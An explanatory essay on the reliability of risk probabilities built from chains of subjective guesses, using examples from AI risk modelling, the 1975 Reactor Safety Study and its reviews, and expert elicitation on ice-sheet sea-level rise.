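# How far to trust a risk probability built from many subjective guesses

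## How guesses are combined into a probability, and how their errors combine

A risk estimate gives the probability that a harmful event will happen within a stated period. For common harms, this probability comes from counting past events. An insurer, for example, can estimate the yearly risk of a house fire from how many of its insured houses had fires in each of the past ten years. Counting doesn't work for harms that have never happened, such as an AI system causing a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. Analysts who still want a probability usually split the path to disaster into steps, ask people to put a number on each step, and combine the numbers. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and climate scientists do it for melting ice sheets. Each number that goes into the calculation is called a parameter estimate, and for the rarest disasters most parameter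 estimates are guesses.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that there is little choice but to use subjective guesses for AI because historical data are lacking, tests under near-real conditions are intractable, and even developers understand only part of how their systems work. They recommend elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing numerical judgements from experts, because numbers let decision-makers rank scenarios, find the step at which AI adds most to the danger, and later compare the estimates with incident records. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that every estimate of extinction risk contains some invented numbers, but concludes that the uncertainty is so large that the estimates are "more likely to confuse than to elucidate". Much of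 this disagreement is about arithmetic, specifically how an error in one guess affects the result when that guess is multiplied by five others.

### Degrees of belief and the product rule

A probability for an event in the coming century is usually a subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in the event, stated as a number between 0 and 1. Defining probability as a long-run frequency causes trouble for things that happen only once, as the coming century will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, which lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for rain as the price at which they would as happily buy as sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If that price is 10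 cents, their degree of belief in rain is 0.1.

A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that stated other events have happened. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the move with a third event C gives the product rule:

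P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A chain is a series of steps that must all happen for an outcome to follow. Its probability is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that all the steps before it have happened. The steps need not be independent. Touzet and colleagues quote a short chain for AI harm that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, times the probability that harm occurs given the misuse. The last factor need not mention the capability, because misuse already implies that it exists. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of harm through this chain is 1%.

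Longer chains magnify small differences of opinion. If a catastrophe needs six steps and someone gives each a conditional probability of 0.7, the product is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. A slightly more worried person who says 0.8 at each step gets 26.2%, and a slightly calmer one who says 0.6 gets 4.7%. The highest result is more than five times the lowest, although each person's guesses are only 0.1 away from 0.7. Hardly anyone could name the evidence that separates a 0.6 from a 0.8 on a question about unbuilt technology.

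### How errors in the guesses combine

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the errors in a product easier to follow. The log of the product is the sum of the logs of the steps, so for a product P of steps p₁, p₂ and so on:

Var(ln P) = Σ Var(ln pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(ln pᵢ, ln pⱼ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of steps. Variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation. Covariance measures how far two errors rise and fall together. It is zero when the errors are independent, and positive when a person who guesses too high on one step tends to guess too high on the other.

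Take six small parameters, each with a best guess of 1 in 10 and each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that one standard deviation on the log scale stretches from half the guess to double it. The product is one in a million. If the errors are independent, the six variances add, the standard deviation grows by the square root of 6, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5. If the errors move together perfectly, the standard deviations themselves add and the factor is 2 to the sixth power, or 64. "One in a million" then covers a range from 1 in 64 million to about 1 in 16,000, and that is only one standard deviation. Cases in between follow from the same formula:

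| Correlation between the errors in any two steps | Uncertainty factor of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 64 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 doubles the factor. Some correlation is hard to avoid when the same person supplies all six numbers, because their general pessimism about technology or faith in institutions affects every guess.

Errors can also cancel. If someone sets one step's probability at twice its correct value and the next at half, the product is still right. This happens easily when the boundary between two steps is vague and doubt that belongs to one gets counted in the other. In the formula, it appears as a negative covariance.

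Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, pointed out that multiplicative models are used throughout risk assessment, and that a desk calculator is enough to work out their uncertainty when the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logs of the uncertain quantities follow a bell curve. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. titotal therefore expects estimates made by multiplying many guesses to scatter over orders of magnitude. A lognormal distribution is also lopsided, with a mean well above its median, and this gap matters a good deal once analysts replace single guesses with ranges.

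Errors of a factor of 2 in both directions are not possible for probabilities near 1. A guess of 0.1 can be too high or too low by that factor, but a guess of 0.7 cannot be too low by it, because no probability exceeds 1. A bell curve around the log of 0.7 with that spread puts about 30% of its weight on probabilities above 1. The formula for the variance of the log remains exact, but the assumption that each guess is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor no longer holds.

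A common fix is to apply the factor to the odds. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3. Doubling the odds gives 0.82 and halving them gives 0.54, so the product of six such probabilities could be anywhere from 2.4% to 31% if they all err in the same direction by that much. There is rarely a neat formula for mixtures of large and small probabilities, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a range of plausible values, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Touzet and colleagues recommend the method for AI but warn of "garbage in, garbage out", since the ranges are often guesses too.

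Some AI developers defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a given use. A safety case may need many claims to hold at once, so a reviewer has to be more confident in each claim than in the conclusion. For example, to be 99% sure of a conclusion that rests on six equally strong claims, the reviewer has to be about 99.8% sure of each, given the ones before it, and very few judgements about AI systems are that certain.

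### Wrong inputs, wrong dependence, wrong structure

The final probability can be wrong because the guesses are wrong, the calculation mishandles the dependence between steps, or its structure is wrong.

Guesses about the probability of rare events can be very wrong because people have little basis for setting a lower limit. Someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population still knows that it is between ten thousand and a few billion. But they could put the probability of human extinction from some cause at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion without contradicting anything they know. titotal shows survey results in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Modesty makes some of these errors worse. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years to avoid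 sounding overconfident. The scientific estimate is roughly 1 in 14,000, about 700 times lower.

How a question is asked also affects the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Respondents from the same sample who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million. At least one of those medians is wrong by several orders of magnitude. An analyst could have put the wrong one into a chain of estimates without noticing.

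Dependence between steps is easy to get wrong when multiplying probabilities, because people tend to judge each step by itself. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump's nomination cannot by itself refute the forecast, since events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. titotal argues that it neglected correlation. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that help in the fourth, so the later conditional probabilities should have been higher. With invented but reasonable figures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the first three stages and 0.9 for each of the rest, the answer is 20%.

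The same effect appears in the six-step example. Suppose that governments are equally likely to regulate AI badly, in which case each step towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.9, or well, in which case each has a probability of 0.5. Each step judged alone then has a probability of 0.7, and multiplying six of those gives 11.8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 to the sixth power and 0.5 to the sixth power, which is 27.4%. This is higher because, once the first step has happened, bad regulation is more likely than good, which raises the chance of the second step from 0.70 to 0.76. With other patterns of dependence, the probability that all six steps happen could be anywhere from 0, if every possible future blocks at least one step, to 70%, if the steps always occur together, even though each step alone still has a probability of 0.7. An analyst needs the conditional probabilities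 to work out where in that range the answer falls.

A model's structure can cause errors even when every input is right. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks with more data, from approximation error, which comes from the model's simplifications and remains however much data is added. Their example of the second is a linear model of something that is not linear. They also show how another common simplification, treating events as independent and alike, can fail for a system that detects phishing (the use of fake messages to steal passwords). A simple model gives every attack the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so the model understates the chance that one of them eventually gets through.

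titotal gives a more extreme case, in which the inputs are counts and nobody has guessed at them. Researchers listed over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a regular curve, a power law. Extending the curve until it reaches the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, and a slight downward bend in the line would cut the answer by a factor of 1,000 or more.

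Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a calculation has the right structure, as distinct from doubt about its inputs. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists it alongside parameter uncertainty, which concerns the inputs, and completeness uncertainty, which concerns what the analysis has left out, such as missing steps or an unnoticed flaw in the argument. The number of steps is also a choice about structure. A person who gives 0.7 to almost any plausible-sounding step will report 11.8% for a story told in six steps and 1.4% for the same story told in twelve. If each probability were properly conditional on the earlier steps, the probabilities would rise as the steps got finer and their product would stay the same.

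### What makes an estimate valid

An estimate is valid to the extent that it tracks the quantity it represents. The evidence for validity is mostly past accuracy on comparable questions. Philosophers and statisticians have developed several tests of validity, which differ a lot in how much they establish.

The weakest standard is coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. The usual argument for it is that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives 0.3 to one event, 0.3 to a second event that can't happen together with the first, and 0.5 to "one or the other". An opponent can buy the combined bet from that person for 0.5 and sell them the two separate bets for a total of 0.6. The payouts cancel in every case, and the opponent keeps 0.1. In a chain of conditional steps, incoherence typically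 means that a person says 10% when asked about the catastrophe directly, but gives probabilities for the steps that multiply to 2%. At least one of those numbers must change, but the rules of probability don't determine which.

Coherence does not keep anyone near the truth. Suppose one person gives 0.9 to each of six conditional steps and another gives 0.1. The first arrives at 53% and the second at one in a million. Both have followed the product rule and neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book, yet their answers differ by a factor of about 530,000, and both could be far off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an absurd example: a strict subjectivist, who requires only coherence and proper updating on evidence, has no grounds to object to someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. Strict subjectivism lacks "an analogue of truth", a standard for how well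 probabilities fit the world.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% probability, about 70% occur. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926. He wrote that if someone habitually judges yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree of belief for them to have that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that actually are.

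A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 80% on 50 of the days, 40 of which are wet, and 20% on the other 50, 10 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can separate likely from unlikely events, which forecasters call discrimination or resolution.

The Brier score reflects both qualities at once. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. For a forecast of 0.8:

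- if the event happens, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not happen, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Over the 100 days, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the one who separates the days scores 0.16.

This kind of scoring barely distinguishes between different forecasts of rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their estimates differ tenfold, but the gap between their scores is tiny compared with ordinary forecasting noise. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, about a thousand such questions are needed to expect even one event. A catastrophe that can happen at most once will never provide a series of outcomes to score. Evidence of validity then has to come from other questions that the same people, or the same method, have answered, and somebody has to judge which questions are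 comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying difficulty as the reference class problem. A man's chance of living to 80 differs according to whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group is the right one. Similarly, a good record of forecasting elections or next year's inflation may not carry over to AI.

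### Combining across steps and across people

Risk estimates involve two kinds of aggregation, which means combining several numbers into one. Aggregation across steps multiplies the conditional probabilities along a chain, following the product rule. Aggregation across people merges several experts' answers to the same question, usually with an average or a median. There is no equally authoritative rule for merging opinions, and the choice of method can matter as much as the opinions do.

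Suppose two experts each estimate the probability of each step in a two-step chain. One says 0.9 for both steps and the other says 0.1 for both. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives the mean of 81% and 1%, or 41%. Using a geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two answers) gives 9% in either order. All three results come from the same four guesses, so readers need to know how a report combined its guesses as well as the final figure.

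Asking more people helps to the extent that their errors are independent. The average of nine independent guesses has a third of the standard deviation of one. But if the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation never falls below about 71% of a single expert's, however many experts are asked. Touzet and colleagues therefore want diverse panels, training in calibration, and formal protocols such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's reasons and then revise. titotal worries that without such care, a prominent thinker may say 5% in a report on some new danger, others who know less about it may settle near 5% out of deference, and 5% may soon become the moderate position in that community. Outsiders would see what looks like agreement among many experts, though it would be closer to one guess repeated many times.

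### False precision

False precision is reporting a number more exactly than the evidence allows. The six-step example multiplies out to 11.7649%, but each input was given to only one digit. A person who says "0.7" could mean anything from 0.65 to 0.75, and those limits give products of 7.5% and 17.8%. Even if 0.7 was a good guess, rounding alone leaves the answer uncertain by more than a factor of two, so six such guesses can support little more than "roughly one in ten."

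The extra digits mislead readers. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, a tendency to give numbers too much weight, "especially when they seem precise", even when their accuracy is doubtful. A point estimate (a single best guess without a range) can mislead in the same way, because 12% looks the same whether it comes from ten thousand insurance claims or one person's guess.

Some ways of reporting a risk show its uncertainty better than a single exact figure does. Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into broad bands of odds instead of giving exact figures. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell ranks methods by how much of the uncertainty they show, on a scale that Touzet and colleagues reproduce. A point estimate is in the middle of the scale. A single curve that gives the probability of each level of harm ranks higher, and a family of such curves ranks highest, because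 the distance between the curves shows how far the experts disagree. Six guesses multiplied along one chain yield only a point estimate. A curve needs a probability for each level of harm, and a family of curves needs more than one source for those probabilities, such as several experts working separately.

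## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: component guesses behind an accident probability

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling fails. In the early 1970s no US commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type had suffered such a core melt, so officials could not estimate its probability from past cases. The US Atomic Energy Commission had already polled experts in 1957 about an accident that might kill 3,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission put the accident's probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but conceded that no one knew the exact figure or ever would.

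In 1972 the commission tried a different approach, in a study directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of four million dollars. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often cited by its report number, WASH-1400. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and takes it as a model for similar work on AI. Rasmussen's team estimated how often pumps fail, valves stick and operators make mistakes, and calculated the probability of a core melt from those estimates instead of asking anyone for it directly.

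### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward in time from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe. It forks at each safety system, with one branch for the system working and another for it failing. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. Its probability is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the conditional probability of each branch it takes.

A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes, which meet at "gates". At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies the conditional probabilities. The analyst keeps splitting causes into smaller ones until reaching parts whose failure rates somebody knows or can guess.

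Suppose a pipe bursts and the emergency cooling needs electricity. The pumps run on alternating current (AC), and the controls that switch it on run on direct current (DC). AC fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. Apart from the 0.001 for each type of current, which comes from the team's own teaching example, these numbers are invented:

1. The grid fails with probability 0.1, and the diesels then fail with probability 0.01. This is an AND gate, so AC fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
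2. DC also fails with probability 0.001. Losing either current is enough, so power fails with probability 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.
3. A pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years. A burst followed by a power failure has a frequency of 0.0001 × 0.002, or 0.2 in a million.
4. If the power stays on, the emergency cooling still fails with probability 0.01. That sequence adds 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01, or about 1 in a million.
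5. The two sequences together give about 1.2 core melts per million reactor-years.

Now suppose that whatever disables the grid, perhaps a flood, also disables the diesels one time in ten. AC power then fails with probability 0.01, and the total rises to 2.1 in a million. Engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure, and Rasmussen's team spent much of their effort looking for them.

The real trees were far larger, with about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences for a pressurized-water reactor, one of the two types in the study. Engineers cut these to about 650 by deleting physically meaningless ones, such as those in which pumps run without power. They then cut the list to 78 by dropping sequences that were much less likely than others with a similar release of radioactivity. In 51 of the 78, no more than one safety system failed, so there was no second system for a hidden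 common cause to disable. This pruning made the calculation possible, but it relied on the engineers' understanding of the plant. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove the trees complete.

### Where the failure rates came from

A few hundred reactor-years of experience were too few to show how often most parts fail. The team therefore took most of its failure rates from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical works, which use similar pumps and valves for similar jobs. Reliability specialists used their judgement to decide how far to raise the rate for a part that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. The team had no nuclear experience of a reactor's steel pressure vessel bursting. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, complained that the study was careless about labelling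 which numbers were measurements, which came from models and which were opinions.

The team assigned each failure rate a range. Most ranges spanned a factor of 10 or 100 from end to end, or roughly a factor of 3 or 10 on either side of the middle, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. The team treated every rate as lognormal and combined the rates by Monte Carlo simulation. For the most severe category of release from the pressurized-water reactor, the median probability was 9 in 10 million per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 9 in 100 million to 9 in a million.

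Two safety systems had enough operating experience to check their predicted failure rates, and both predictions were within about a factor of 2 of the observed rates. This is evidence that the predictions are valid, but only for failures frequent enough to be counted.

### The published number

The calculated probability of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by 1980. According to the executive summary, those reactors together were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite hitting a US population centre, at one chance in a million per year. The summary also described other accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

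These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. The summary separately predicted that an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would cause 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, but the comparison with meteorites excluded them. The summary's text gave the core-melt probability as a point estimate, while notes under the charts allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history of the episode says the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

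### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear energy, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included both critics and defenders of the study. The reviewers praised the use of event trees and fault trees, but could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. The study team had often made pessimistic assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising, which pushed the figure up. It had also treated common causes of failure inadequately and perhaps missed some accidents, which pushed the figure down. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of 5 was too small.

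Their clearest example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that stops every rod, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two values and reported 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower value was absurd because nobody believed the rods were fully independent, yet including it made the answer a thousand times lower than the upper value. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the team's answer.

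In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The team added an appendix that put the chance of the fire leading to a core melt at about 1 in 300. The last four working relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air ran out. The appendix treated the time of failure as random, with a 63% chance that the valves would fail sooner than they did. The reviewers compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol. The same formula would give it about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

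The reviewers accepted subjective probabilities in principle. They noted that betting odds on horses are also opinions and agree remarkably well with race results over the long run. Rasmussen's team had used judgement only for single steps, never for the core melt as a whole, and had relied mostly on engineers who knew the equipment. The reviewers called this "necessary and appropriate", except where nobody had any relevant experience. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

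The industry's defenders disputed the direction of the error more than the size of the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

### The regulator's response

In January 1979 Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review. The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare accident sequences or designs, provided they had adequate data and took the criticisms into account.

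Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had listed such interruptions, small leaks and human errors among the main contributors to the risk, and the Lewis review had criticized the NRC for giving them too little attention. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its total was in doubt. A ranking can be right when the total is wrong, because an error that affects every sequence equally doesn't change their order.

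In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a new risk study of five plants. Equipment failure rates still came largely from data. A first draft in 1987 had relied on small, informal groups for questions that data could not settle, such as how much pressure a containment building would face after a melt, and critics objected. For the final version, the analysts recruited panels of outside specialists and trained them in stating probabilities. The specialists studied each question, heard one another's evidence, and then gave their own probability distributions in separate interviews. The analysts recorded the specialists' reasons and averaged the distributions with equal weights. A review committee, whose comments the commission printed with the report, commended the study for consulting people outside the project. The procedure made the guesses traceable and showed where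 experts disagreed, but it did not test whether the experts were accurate, which later protocols set out to do.

### Predictions against the operating record

NUREG-1150 estimated the frequency of core damage, a slightly broader category than core melt. Its mean estimates for accidents that begin inside the plant differed about eightyfold between the five plants:

| Source | Frequency per reactor-year |
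|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 |
| NUREG-1150, lowest plant (Grand Gulf) | about 1 in 250,000 |
| NUREG-1150, highest plant (Zion) | about 1 in 3,000 |
| US record to the mid-2020s: one core in roughly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 |
| World record to the mid-2020s: five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 |

Much of Zion's high figure came from the risk that its coolant pump seals would fail, which engineers had not properly recognised in 1975. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100. NUREG-1150 also urged caution about any frequency below 1 in 100,000, because its analysis might have left something out.

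The US record is consistent with the 1975 estimate. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there is a 22% chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. But because the record contains only one event, it is also consistent with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimate looked much worse in March 1979, when only about 400 reactor-years had passed and the implied chance of a melt in that time was 2%. Changes to the plants after Three Mile Island also complicate the comparison, because the later reactor-years come from somewhat different plants.

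The worldwide record includes a melt at Chernobyl in 1986, in a type of reactor that the study did not cover, and three at Fukushima in 2011. The Fukushima melts were not independent, because a single tsunami flooded the backup power for all three reactors. Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk in the United States, but the Lewis review was unconvinced about earthquakes. The record suggests that the 1975 core-melt estimate was within about a factor of ten of the truth. It cannot be used to test the much smaller probabilities that the summary compared with meteorites.

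### Missing branches

Leaving a cause out of a fault tree gives it a probability of zero. In their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such omissions. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, vandalism and "all other problems". Students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems".

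Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those branches, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. Expertise in the subject may therefore not be enough for a reviewer to notice what a diagram leaves out.

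The same researchers found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this "unpacking" effect more generally in *Support Theory* (1994). When they asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. This probably happens because people think of only some of the things a general label covers.

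Unpacking does not reliably improve an estimate. It helped when it raised the estimate for natural causes, which account for more than 90% of US deaths. But it also raised the average answer for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, when the true share was below 10%. An analyst who relies on judgement can therefore raise a total by naming more ways for a disaster to happen, or lower it by naming fewer, with no change in the evidence. Splitting a chain of events into more steps, however, tends to lower the result.

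### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a complete tree with good inputs gives a probability only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A risk report supplies only P(X given A). The Reactor Safety Study's worst accident, with 3,300 early deaths, had a calculated probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Ord and colleagues use the same figure for an imaginary report. They suppose that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The formula gives:

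0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The two new numbers are also guesses, though there is some evidence for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These rates are only loosely relevant, because a reactor study is not a medical paper and many errors do not overturn the conclusion. To assess the chance of a flaw better, Ord and colleagues split soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. The treatment of the Browns Ferry valves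 fails the second condition. The third failed in the case of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999 after one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
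| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The reply is therefore a sound objection to "one in a million" as an estimate, because that figure is no more valid than the guesses behind it, but it does not justify "one in a billion". Anyone who keeps that number and accepts a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in the argument needs separate grounds for believing that the catastrophe would have a probability well below one in a million even if the argument failed. The operating record could not provide those grounds in 1975, since 200 reactor-years without a core melt rule out only rates above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year.

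Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the probability it gives. It raises an estimate of one in a billion because almost any alternative is higher. An estimate of 10% could move either way, but a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change it. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own errors, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed. They recommend looking for a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two reactor studies that use the same failure rates and fault trees would not be independent.

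## Expert judgement on melting ice sheets: testing experts before using their numbers

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure experts' accuracy, a step missing from NUREG-1150. The analyst asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to those who answer well. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used this method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. Cooke was one of the paper's five authors.

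Researchers turned to experts because physical models of ice sheets were not good enough. Satellites had watched the ice for only about 25 years, too short a time to separate natural fluctuations from a lasting response to warming. The models also left out or simplified poorly understood processes. The most disputed of these is marine ice-cliff instability. Floating shelves of ice hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If a shelf breaks up, it may expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight, which collapses and exposes another. In its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave median projections for sea-level rise by 2150 with very high emissions of 1.35 metres without this process and 3.48 metres with it.

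### The experts and their questions

Bamber and colleagues held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 ice-sheet researchers in Washington and nine near London. They had invited nine others, but four could not come and five did not wish to. At each two-day workshop, the experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered alone, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

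An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall (accumulation) and loses it as meltwater (runoff) and as ice that flows into the sea (discharge). The experts estimated all three for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates from 2050 to 2300, assuming warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100. For each of these 72 quantities, they gave a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. An expert who gives 30 cm as a 95% value thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is higher.

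The final estimate is a sum, runoff plus discharge minus accumulation for all three ice sheets, so errors add instead of multiplying. The total is still more uncertain if the errors tend to go in the same direction. The experts therefore also answered questions such as this: if Greenland's discharge exceeds your 95% value, how likely is its runoff to exceed your 95% value too? If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. Including the experts' answers about dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Assuming perfect dependence would have made them too high. For 5°C of warming, the 95% values of the three ice sheets in 2100 add up to 238 cm, but the 95% value of their total is 178 cm, because all three are unlikely to reach such extremes together.

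### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method is called the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. The questions with known answers are called seed questions. One seed question in an earlier ice-sheet exercise by Bamber and Aspinall was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost, on average, in 2009/10. The 2018 experts answered 16 seed questions, giving 5%, 50% and 95% values as they did for the real questions.

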